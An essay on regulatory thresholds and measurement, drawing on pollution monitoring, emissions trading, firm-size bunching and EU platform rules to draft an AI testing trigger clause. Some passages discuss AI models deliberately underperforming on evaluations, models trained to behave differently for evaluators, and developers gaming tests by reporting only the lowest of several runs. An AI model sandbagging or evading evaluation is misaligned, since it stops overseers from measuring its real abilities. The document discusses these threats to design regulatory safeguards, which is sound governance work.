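The government also assigned outside companies to run the monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found that cities then gave other contracts to their assigned company or to related firms, and that air pollution figures dropped around the time of signing. The assignments had this effect on contracts in cities where officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. The assignments were unrelated to a city's economy or earlier pollution, so differences between the cities each company received are unlikely to explain the pattern.

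This finding matters for laws such as California's proposed AB 1 because, even if the state assigns the evaluators, a developer could still offer consulting work to an evaluator's firm or jobs to its staff. The law could ban such dealings during the assignment and for several years afterwards, but this would make qualified evaluators even harder to recruit.

Checking for a break at the cutoff would be harder with AI because there would be less data. Chinese cities produced thousands of daily readings, whereas a developer might release ten major models in a year. A regulator could use the check on figures that developers report daily, such as how often agents trigger safety alarms, but not on a handful of capability scores.

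### Power plants and the cost of a missing reading

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. A plant needs a permit for every ton it emits and can trade permits with other plants. A plant that under-reported its emissions could sell permits it should have used, so the market depends on accurate measurement.

The plants own and operate the monitors, which measure the gas in each chimney at least every 15 minutes. Each plant sends EPA the hourly figures every quarter. It also has to check its monitors every day against gas of a known concentration, and testers regularly compare them with a separate set of instruments. EPA's computers search the submitted figures for errors and unlikely values.

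The program also removes the benefit of switching a monitor off. The plant must use a substitute value for any hour without a valid reading, and for long gaps that value gets harsher as the monitor becomes less reliable.

| Share of operating hours with valid readings | Sulphur dioxide value for a long gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | At least as high as 90% of recent readings |
| 90% to 95% | At least as high as 95% of recent readings |
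| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce |

Covered plants' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Vitali Fioletov and colleagues at Environment Canada later used satellite data to check part of this fall, and found that sulphur dioxide around the largest coal plants had declined by about as much as the plants reported. Monitoring was not responsible for the whole reduction, since cheap low-sulphur coal and other rules also contributed.

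Continuous monitors are not enough on their own. Chinese power plants had similar monitors when the government tightened sulphur limits in 2014, and their reported concentrations dropped. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared the reports with satellite data and found much weaker evidence of a reduction in the regions with the strictest new limits.

Training compute is the AI measure most like sulphur emissions, because it can also be recorded continuously. A law could copy the emissions rule on missing data by counting any unrecorded hour as if the chips had run at peak speed. For a developer whose chips normally achieve 40% of that speed, a lost hour would count 2.5 times as much as a recorded one, so losing records would bring the developer closer to the threshold than keeping them would. This method doesn't suit capability tests, because assuming the worst about every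 test that went wrong could classify a harmless model as dangerous. If a test result is missing, the law can instead require the developer to repeat the test before release.

### Making concealment an offence

US law prohibits defeat devices, which are software or hardware that weaken emissions controls in normal use, unless an exception applies. Carmakers must also tell EPA about any software that changes how the controls work. Regulators could therefore act against Volkswagen for installing and hiding a defeat device, without proving that any particular car had made someone ill. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, or about $4,700 for each of the roughly 590,000 affected cars in the United States.

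An AI law could likewise prohibit training a model to behave differently for evaluators, and require developers to declare every difference between the version they tested and the version they sell. California already bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a single rigged evaluation could cover a model with hundreds of millions of users. A fine based on the number of users, or on revenue from the model, would rise with the scale of the deception, as Volkswagen's did.

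A developer that reports crossing a threshold should face a much smaller penalty than one that hides it. If both face the same fine, a company that has already crossed has little reason to report it. Penalties also give a developer a reason to report signs that its model is underperforming on purpose, but they deter only people, so they don't help when a model does this without anyone noticing.

### A carbon reserve that can work backwards

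A rule can lead to bad results even when nobody falsifies the measurement. In the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Firms can save unused allowances for later years. A large surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis and kept allowance prices low for a decade, which gave firms little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

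The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission works out the surplus by subtracting emissions and cancelled allowances from the total supply. The reserve then follows fixed rules:

- above 1,096 million, it takes in allowances equal to 24% of the surplus, which governments would otherwise have auctioned;
- from 833 million to 1,096 million, it takes in only the amount above 833 million;
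- from 400 million to 833 million, it does nothing;
- below 400 million, it releases 100 million allowances for sale.

The surplus was about 1,023 million allowances at the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The reserve will therefore take in about 190 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. By the end of that period, the count will be 20 months old.

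The original version had no middle band. Perino, Willner and colleagues explain in *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* that a surplus slightly above 833 million removed 200 million allowances from auctions, while one slightly below removed none. This jump encouraged traders to speculate about which side of the threshold the surplus would fall on. The EU added the middle band in 2023. It ends at 1,096 million because both formulas give 263 million there (24% of 1,096 million, and 1,096 million minus 833 million).

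In July 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the 24% rate to 12% from 2028. The formulas would then give the same result at 947 million, which ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) gives as the new upper threshold.

| Surplus (millions) | Taken in under the original rule | Since 2023 | Proposed from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 840 | 202 | 7 | 7 |
| 947 | 227 | 114 | 114 |
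| 1,023 | 246 | 190 | 123 |
| 1,200 | 288 | 288 | 144 |

Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, reports that the reserve held over 3 billion allowances at the end of 2022, and that a rule limiting its size cancelled 2.5 billion of them the next day. The reserve also worked as intended during the pandemic, when emissions dropped unexpectedly and firms had more allowances left over, by absorbing part of the extra surplus. A Commission review in 2021 concluded that the reserve had fully achieved its objectives.

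Perino and colleagues disagree, because the reserve can have the opposite of its intended effect when firms anticipate a change. Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in 2035. Allowances will be less scarce then, so their price falls today. Firms respond by emitting, say, 20 million tonnes more this year and saving fewer allowances. The surplus is then 980 million instead of 1,000 million, so the reserve takes in 147 million instead of 167 million. If the reserve would eventually have cancelled the 20 million allowances it no longer takes in, firms can now use them, and a policy meant to reduce emissions has raised the total by 20 million tonnes.

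This happens because the surplus measures how many allowances firms have saved, which is a poor proxy for how scarce they expect allowances to be. Between 2017 and 2021, the price rose roughly tenfold while the surplus stayed fairly stable. Perino and colleagues would use the price instead, as carbon markets in California and the north-eastern United States do. When the coal announcement lowered the price, a price rule would have withdrawn allowances instead of leaving more in the market. Speculators can also move the price, but a price rule would counter that movement, whereas the present reserve can reinforce their mistakes.

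The EU has kept the surplus as its measure and is revising the numbers. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling reserve allowances above 400 million and keep them as a buffer (European Commission, *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). Member states and Parliament instead agreed in October to keep the cancellations but raise the limit to 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*).

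The July proposal, which legislators are still considering, would also lower the thresholds by 4% a year from 2029, to keep pace with the shrinking supply of allowances. It would remove the remaining cliff by increasing releases gradually as the surplus dropped from 400 million to 300 million. In October EU ministers approved a similar gradual release for a second carbon market, covering road transport and buildings, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026).

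The third change would subtract airlines' past net demand from the measured surplus, lowering it by about 173 million allowances. If this had been applied to the surplus at the end of 2025, this year's intake under the current rules would have been about 17 million instead of 190 million, even though firms would hold the same number of allowances.

In *Out of balance*, an assessment for the German research institute Öko-Institut, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) expect the falling thresholds, gradual releases and new definition to make the reserve more responsive. They warn that halving the intake rate and ending cancellations, as the Commission wanted, would weaken the reserve's ability to remove a surplus.

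Lawmakers writing AI rules can copy the gradual band for duties that vary in amount. The number of days that outside evaluators spend on a model could rise with its training compute, so a developer would gain little by stopping just short of a threshold. A ban on release can't work this way, because a developer either releases a model or doesn't.

The problem with expectations also applies to rules for AI agents. Suppose a law relaxes monitoring of a developer when its agents cause fewer incidents, and the developer announces a much more capable agent for next year. Customers may postpone new projects until it arrives. The current agents then do less work and cause fewer incidents, so monitoring relaxes shortly before the risk increases. Counting incidents per task would remove most of this effect. Before choosing a measure, a drafter can check for such reversals by asking how the measure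 would change today if everyone learned that the danger would grow next year.

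## Firms that stay just below the line

A company can also avoid a rule without falsifying anything, by staying small enough that the rule doesn't apply. It might stop hiring, sell assets or split itself in two, much as Nvidia designed chips to score just below the export limits. Better measurement won't prevent this, because the reported figure is true. Economists can use the pattern that avoidance leaves in the data to estimate what a rule costs.

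### Measuring a pile-up

Economists call an excess of firms just below a threshold bunching. To detect it, they compare the actual number of firms of each size with an estimate of what the number would be without the rule. Small firms outnumber large ones, and in many countries the numbers roughly follow a power law:

number of firms with n employees ≈ k × n^(−β)

Economists estimate the constants k and β from firms whose size the rule is unlikely to have affected. If β is 2, there should be about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so a bulge just below a threshold and a dip just above it are easy to see.

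### France's 50-employee rules

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council to represent staff and sharing profits with them. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, report that 1,213 firms declared 49 employees in their tax returns for 2018, while only 537 declared 50, a drop of 56%.

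Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties. In their model, more productive firms employ more workers. A firm that would otherwise employ 52 people may earn more by stopping at 49, while a much more productive one will grow past the threshold and accept the duties. If the duties were a single fixed cost, they would produce a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but hardly affect larger firms. If they raise the cost of every worker, all firms above the threshold will employ slightly fewer people, and there will be fewer firms at each size beyond 50.

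The duties that start at the line were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the larger loss therefore comes from France's rigid wages, which turn higher labour costs into unemployment. Workers lose most, and small firms gain because they pay lower wages without bearing the duties. In a later summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017) caution that these costs don't prove the rules excessive, since they did not measure the public benefits.

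The spike at 49 turned out to come from firms under-reporting their workforce. Employers declare their number of employees in their tax returns, and the tax authorities neither check nor use it. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recalculated the same figure from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

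Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% once declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when actual headcount reached 50. A trade union looking for firms that ought to have a council can usually see only the published figure.

The best-known example of firms staying small therefore largely reflected firms under-reporting their size. Garicano and colleagues had also tested payroll data and found a similar cost, because their estimate depends mainly on how far the firm-size line drops beyond 50 employees, not on the spike just below that threshold. But their model assumes that firms above the threshold bear the duties, and many evidently did not.

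Payroll data do show a fainter effect. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no pile-up just below 50, but on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a power law predicts. If all these extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018. Such an excess is weaker evidence than a pile-up just below 50, because something other than the rule could cause it. The researchers also looked for firms that expanded without hiring, by creating subsidiaries, buying machines or taking on interns and apprentices, and found no sign that the threshold caused any of this. Garicano and colleagues had reported that firms did split up and invest more.

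### American banks below $10 billion

Banks have less freedom to misstate their size because supervisors examine their accounts. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, a US bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments, and report to a new consumer regulator. A bank with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules.

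Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found more banks than expected just below both the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. They found no such excess there before the Act. They also found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, which suggests that banks were not simply aiming for round numbers.

To turn the excess into a cost, they work out which bank would be indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and accepting the rules. If r is the size that bank would otherwise choose, divided by the threshold, then in the simplest version of their model:

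cost of the rules as a share of profits = 1 − (1 + ln r) / r

| Size the bank would otherwise choose, relative to the threshold | Cost that would make shrinking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% above | 0.12% of profits |
| 10% above | 0.43% |
| 25% above | 2.1% |
| 50% above | 6.3% |

A bank loses little profit by shrinking a few per cent, because the last loans it gives up were barely profitable. Even a rule that costs little can therefore cause visible bunching below the threshold. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the rules at $10 billion cost 0.41% of profits, enough to make a bank that would have had $11 billion shrink to the threshold. Crossing $50 billion cost a further 0.11%, bringing the total for a bank of that size to about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates in surveys were usually much higher, so a regulator who hears that a threshold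 is ruinous can check the claim against what firms do near it.

### Dividing a disease

Some thresholds give companies benefits for staying below them. Under the US Orphan Drug Act, a company that develops a drug for a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans can get a tax credit for its clinical trials and seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for that disease. A company can try to qualify by defining the disease more narrowly. If 600,000 Americans have a cancer with four equally common genetic types, each type affects only 150,000 people, which is below the threshold.

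The economist Wesley Yin found in 2009 that some of the research the Act stimulated went into such subdivisions of more common diseases. This doesn't prove abuse, since a drug may work in only one genetic type. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that about a third of orphan approvals went to drugs that were already sold for common conditions or that had several orphan approvals. The second group is harder to criticise, because a drug that treats three rare diseases may be what Congress wanted.

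The FDA accepts a subdivision of patients only if a property of the drug, such as its toxicity or how it works, makes it unsuitable for the other patients. A company can't qualify just by testing its drug on a narrow group. An AI law could use a similar test for a developer that divides one system into several models to keep each below a compute threshold. The developer would have to show a technical reason for the division.

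The date of the count also matters, because the law counts patients when the company applies. In March 2020 the FDA gave orphan status to remdesivir as a treatment for COVID-19, because the United States still had far fewer than 200,000 cases. Its maker, Gilead, gave up the status within days after public criticism, but the FDA would not have revoked it merely because the disease spread.

### Counting users in Europe

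The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for a yearly independent audit. The duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service and end if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

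Platforms count their own users and publish the result every six months. Anyone who sees content on the platform counts as a user, even without an account or a purchase. Platforms can leave out bots. The Act allows the Commission to prescribe a detailed method, but it had not done so when the first counts were due in February 2023, so companies had to choose their own methods.

Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024, four million short of the threshold, and later said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. It argued that most of its service was private messaging, which the platform rules don't cover. The Financial Times reported that the Commission was checking the figure. Pornhub had reported 33 million in 2023, but the Commission concluded from its own inquiries that the site had at least 45 million and designated it that December.

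Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed which of its visitors counted toward the threshold. It had about 83 million monthly users, but much of what it sold was its own stock, and the platform rules apply only to goods that other sellers offer on the site. Zalando therefore counted users in proportion to those sellers' share of sales, which gave about 31 million. The EU's General Court rejected this method in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' goods, and it held that the Commission was therefore entitled to count them all. The ruling gives a company that wants to exclude some of its users a good reason to keep records that distinguish them.

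A week later the same court ruled against the Commission in cases brought by Meta and TikTok. The Commission charges large platforms for the cost of supervising them, partly according to their number of users. It had set out its counting method in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. The court annulled the fees because the Act required the Commission to adopt the method in a delegated act. It did not object to the count itself, and it let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake.

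The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, combines several measures. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets both of these conditions:

- it has yearly EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- one of its core services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

A company can try to rebut the presumption. Apple and Microsoft succeeded in February 2024, when the Commission accepted that iMessage and the Bing search engine were not important enough gateways between businesses and customers, despite their size. ByteDance failed to rebut it for TikTok, and the General Court upheld the Commission's decision. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds. It did so in April 2024 with Apple's iPad operating system, which had eleven times the required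 number of business users but slightly fewer ordinary users than required.

### Revenue or research spending for AI companies

Suppose the heavier duties that the state AI laws impose above $500 million in revenue cost $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 25 cents of each additional dollar as profit. The developer would need $520 million in revenue to make as much profit as it would at $500 million. If it expected revenue between those figures, it would make more profit by keeping its revenue at $500 million.

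Few AI companies are likely to end a year in the range just below the line, because successful ones grow so fast. A developer whose revenue doubles every year has only about a one in eighteen chance of ending a given year in that range. Services can also pass a threshold quickly. By OpenAI's own counts, ChatGPT's search feature had about 41 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the next six.

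A developer near the threshold could more easily move revenue from one year to the next. The laws apply based on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company heading for $510 million could delay the duties by a year if it postponed a $20 million contract from December to January.

A revenue threshold also misses companies that spend heavily on research before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. A company like this would stay in the lower tier until it earned enough revenue, however capable its models became.

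In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a trigger that would cover such companies. Their sample clause applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending removes most of the delay of waiting for a year's accounts.

They argue that the law should regulate these developers as companies instead of regulating each model. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the methods for building models. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model, such as the theft of a secret training technique, sabotage by an employee, or a system made of hundreds of small models working together. A rule for each "new model" has to define when an altered model becomes a new one, whereas a company can report regularly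 on everything it is building. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities, unlike one based on spending, also gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every nine months, as the required compute does, a model that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $63 million in three years. A spending threshold is therefore better at covering the companies likely to develop a dangerous capability first than those that copy it later.

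A developer could also understate its research spending by labeling research as product maintenance. A regulator could compare the reported figure with the research costs the developer claims for tax relief. The developer gains by reporting less to the regulator and more to the tax authority, so a large gap between the two figures would be a reason to investigate. The headcounts in French tax returns had no such check.

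### Which remedies work

Counting affiliates together stops a company from staying below a threshold simply by dividing its revenue or research among subsidiaries. The state AI laws already count affiliates' revenue together. In France, a court or an agreement can treat linked firms as one unit and add up their employees, and the Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split a service to escape its thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American banking and labour law have tests for common control, and they expect evasion by the few companies at the frontier of AI to be obvious. A harder case is an independent start-up that relies on a large company for money and chips. If the large company does not control the start-up, adding their revenues together would subject a small firm to duties designed for a very large one.

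Raising duties in steps reduces the incentive to stop at any one of them. In 2019 US regulators replaced the $50 billion bank threshold with steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, bunching below $50 billion then declined, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. Some bunching appeared below $100 billion, where banks faced new kinds of requirements, and less below $250 billion, where existing requirements mostly became stricter. Only a handful of banks are near the two higher thresholds, and pandemic deposits and inflation were enlarging banks anyway, so the comparison is suggestive at best. One drawback of the change was that Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion in assets, was in the lightest of the new categories when it failed.

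France instead gave firms more time. Since 2020, many of the duties have started only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row, and one full year below 50 restarts the count. A firm could employ 60 people in four years out of every five and never face those duties. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the gap at 50 in the tax returns narrowed, but it had begun to narrow before the change, and there was no effect in the payroll figures. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI, since a developer could build several generations of models in that time.

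A rebuttable presumption helps companies that are large but harmless. A company that expects to rebut it has less reason to stay below the threshold, though it still has to pay to argue its case, and the regulator has to judge it. The presumption does not address dangerous companies below the threshold.

Only a power to designate covers that company. It also gives developers less reason to stay below the threshold deliberately, because one that holds its revenue at $499 million can no longer be sure of escaping the duties. But it means that smaller companies can't tell from the number alone whether they are exempt. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by listing the grounds for designation, such as research spending or a model's test results, and by giving the company several months to comply, as the Digital Services Act does.

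## Drafting and testing a trigger clause: a worked example

After picking a measure, a drafter has to write it into a rule that an evaluator can apply and a court can interpret. The hypothetical clause below requires outside safety testing once an AI model becomes good enough at AI research. "The agency" is whichever public body the legislature puts in charge.

1. Purpose: independent experts should examine an AI model before its developer relies on it to build more capable ones.
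2. First filter: a developer must submit a model for the research test if it used more than 10^25 operations to train it. It must also do so if it used more than 10^24 and the model scores above 40 on a short public screening test.
3. Main measure: the research test scores, from 0 to 100, how well a model completes AI research tasks without human help.
4. Threshold: a model crosses the threshold if it scores above 60.
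5. Measurer: the agency assigns an evaluator to run the test, and declares within 14 days whether the model has crossed.
6. Consequence: after a crossing, the developer may not release the model or use it for capabilities activities until an outside team has tested its safety. This hold ends after 60 days unless the agency gives written reasons for extending it.
7. Backstop date: from 1 January 2029, the developer must have an outside team test every model that meets the filter, whatever its score.
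8. Updating: the agency reviews the filter, the tests and the threshold every six months and may replace any of them. The old ones apply until it does.
9. Default: if the agency has no valid score for a model, it treats the model as having crossed.

### Why the clause has these parts

The clause's purpose follows Kaplan's argument that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight while so much about alignment remains uncertain. Stating this purpose helps officials recognise a false alarm, as when British unemployment reached the Bank of England's threshold while the economy still had slack.

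The filter spares most developers the full research test. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for companies behind the frontier, is similar. A company checks its best models on simple, inexpensive benchmarks and starts fuller safety measures if a model scores too high. The cutoff scores are conservative because such benchmarks only roughly indicate dangerous abilities. The company also forecasts how much training compute would push its models past those scores. In the model clause, the screening test catches efficient models that a compute threshold alone would miss. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $1.6 million, so most university projects would be exempt even from the screening test. The filter still needs checking. If it exempts 5% of the models that would have crossed the research test's threshold, the overall rule misses at least that 5%,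 however good the research test is.

Developers already know how to use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used such thresholds. The clause applies the test before the developer uses the model internally, because a measurement that comes late leaves little time to act, as American regulators found with bank capital.

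A score of 60 has to correspond to some ability outside the test. Suppose the agency gives the same tasks to junior researchers at AI companies and they average 60. A model that scores higher could then do much of a junior researcher's work, at least on tasks like these. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests another way to connect a quick test to a real danger. In its weapons example, a human expert plays a future AI model and advises novices in a laboratory. Testers can use the conversations to identify where advice helps most, then write questions for real models based on those moments.

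The agency chooses the evaluator and should bar it from working for the developer for some years after the evaluation, because Chinese cities gave other contracts to the firms that ran their pollution monitors. The evaluator should also keep the tasks secret, because Volkswagen's engineers could write software to cheat on a published emissions test.

The hold applies only to the model that crosses the threshold, so a rival's crossing gives other developers no reason to rush, unlike the approaching limit that drove investors out of American money market funds. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call this kind of consequence a freeze, meaning that companies can't use models above a chosen capability level for AI research. They judge a cap on research compute to be as good as a freeze or slightly better, because it slows progress immediately, but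 they would ideally combine the two. The example clause imposes only a temporary freeze because its purpose is to get the model tested.

Westover (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which criticises rules that halt a developer only when outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover argues that such rules may act too late, fail to address the risk that someone steals the developer's methods, and leave auditors making contested judgements under pressure to let development continue. Part of this applies to the model clause, which allows training to continue during the hold. A developer whose scores rise by two points a month would have a model scoring about four points higher after 60 days. The outside team's findings would also be open to dispute, even if the score were not. Westover would prefer to slow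 development now, for instance by barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. That rule needs no capability test, but it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

The backstop date brings in only the outside tests, without the hold, so being early costs less.

For the updating rule, the drafter can borrow from two American texts, compared in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, that kept a threshold in force even if officials were late to set a new one. President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to define the models it covered, and used 10^26 operations until the department did so. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency set the compute number from 1 January 2027, but kept the original number in force if the agency had not acted by then. However, SB 1047 would have let the agency change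 only the compute numbers, and fixed the cost condition in the statute. The model clause also lets the agency replace the measure itself, which American export officials could not do when their measure became obsolete.

A valid score may be missing because the developer withheld access, because the model appeared to underperform on purpose, or because models have become too good for the test to tell them apart. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has published a warning that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect, so this default could apply often. Like the harsh substitute values for missing readings at American power plants, the default gives the developer a reason to supply the data. The clause needs an exception for when the agency has no evaluator free, so that the developer is not penalised, and a deadline by which the agency must then run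 the test.

### Testing the threshold with numbers

Suppose the research test has a standard error of 3 points. About two-thirds of its results then fall within 3 points of the model's true score, which is the average the model would get over endless repetitions of the test. A test of about 267 separate pass-or-fail tasks has this standard error when a model passes 60% of them. Halving the error would take four times as many tasks.

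The table gives the probability that each of three models sets off the trigger, assuming that errors are normally distributed and independent between runs.

| Rule | True score 57 | True score 60 | True score 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run above 60 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Two runs, both above 60 | 2.5% | 25% | 71% |
| Lowest of five runs above 60 | 0.01% | 3% | 42% |
| One run above 57 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
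| Lowest of five runs above 57 | 3% | 42% | 89% |
| Average of five runs above 60 | 1.3% | 50% | 99% |
| Average of five runs above 58 | 23% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Under the clause as drafted, a model at 57 has a 16% chance of triggering it falsely, and a model at 63 has a 16% chance of not triggering it when it should. Requiring two runs to agree almost eliminates the false trigger at 57 but raises the chance of missing the model at 63 to 29%. Lowering the threshold by 3 points instead cuts the chance of missing the model at 63 to 2%, but the model at 57 then triggers the clause half the time.

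The best rule depends on how many models there are of each kind and what each error costs. Suppose ten models at 57 are tested for every one at 63. Ignoring the cost of the extra run, requiring two runs to agree is the cheapest of the three rules if a missed alarm costs less than ten times as much as a false alarm. The lower mark is cheapest if a missed alarm costs more than about 25 times as much. A two-month release delay could cost a leading developer tens of millions of dollars, so the lower mark would need to prevent damage in the high hundreds of millions or more to justify its false alarms.

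A worse problem is that the clause as drafted doesn't say how many times a developer may test a model. With the model at 63, a developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score avoids the trigger 58% of the time. It could openly get the same 58% chance if the clause let it appeal up to four high scores by asking for another run, and a single low score settled the matter. Lowering the mark to 57 reduces the chance to 11%, which is still almost five times the rate for an honest developer under the same mark.

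Registration addresses this by requiring the developer to tell the agency about each run before it starts, so the agency can see if a result is missing. If the developer registers one run, it has only one score to report, and the chance of escape returns to 16%. If it registers five and the agency averages all of them, the standard error falls from 3 to about 1.3. The model at 63 then escapes about 1% of the time, and the model at 57 causes a false alarm about as often. Averaging therefore reduces both errors, whereas moving the mark reduces one but increases the other.

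The agency must still count runs that went badly for an ordinary reason, such as a crashed computer. If a developer could discard those runs, it might find a fault in every high-scoring run. The evaluator should decide whether a run is valid before seeing its score, and repeat any invalid run.

These gains also depend on using new tasks for each run. Suppose most of the error comes from the choice of tasks, because some tasks suit one model better than another. If task choice contributes a standard deviation of 2.4 and everything else contributes 1.8, the total is still 3 (the square root of 2.4² + 1.8²). Running the same tasks five times reduces only the smaller part, leaving a total standard deviation of about 2.5. The trigger then fires for the model at 63 only 88% of the time, hardly better than after a single run. A developer that had practised on the same tasks in private would also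 know beforehand whether they suited its model.

If the mark is set at 60, a model with a true score of exactly 60 has an even chance of escaping the trigger, even when five runs are averaged. With a two-point margin, which lowers the mark to 58, the trigger fires for that model 93% of the time, but it also fires falsely 23% of the time for a model with a true score of 57. A developer that submitted four new versions a year, all with a true score of 57, would face at least one false alarm in about 65% of years. If the agency found that rate too high, it could pay for more runs and narrow the margin.

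Paragraph 4 should therefore read: "A model crosses the threshold if it averages above 58 over five runs with different tasks. The developer must register each run in advance, and the evaluator must report every result to the agency."

### Defining "capabilities activities"

Paragraph 6 stops a developer from using the model for "capabilities activities", so developers will argue about what the phrase covers, much as Credit Suisse's bondholders have argued about what counted as government support. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition in November for a related purpose, limiting the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They want it to meet three conditions:

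- restricting the activities should substantially slow AI progress;
- this should remain true when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the restriction;
- reasonable experts should largely agree on which activities it covers.

Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and the public keeps its access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

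*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also makes AI safer. Its main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI models inside the company to help with any of these. Serving customers doesn't normally count, but it does if the company later trains on the conversations. In the paper's example of an unrestricted company, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and serving customer conversations that are later used for training takes another 2%.

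A crisp definition is hard to give, and *Defining alignment research* explains why one based on effects is especially difficult: good research often connects several fields in ways that nobody foresaw, and work done to make AI safer has sometimes made it more capable. IFP, a think tank, takes a narrower approach. It would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move resources away from them once a threshold was crossed. That would leave more ordinary research alone, but someone would have to identify the risky activities in advance.

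Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This works for a cap on compute, but it would create a loophole in the model clause, because a strong model might suggest a better way to train its successor in a conversation that costs a few dollars. So the clause can't exempt small uses, and an auditor would struggle to tell which of thousands of short conversations had helped the company's research.

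For a 60-day hold, the simplest solution is a very broad definition: "Capabilities activities means every use of the model inside the company, except testing or securing it, or safety research that the agency has approved." This definition would stop an engineer from using the new model to write billing software, which has nothing to do with AI research. But the engineer could use an older model for two months, and the agency would not have to decide what each piece of work was for.

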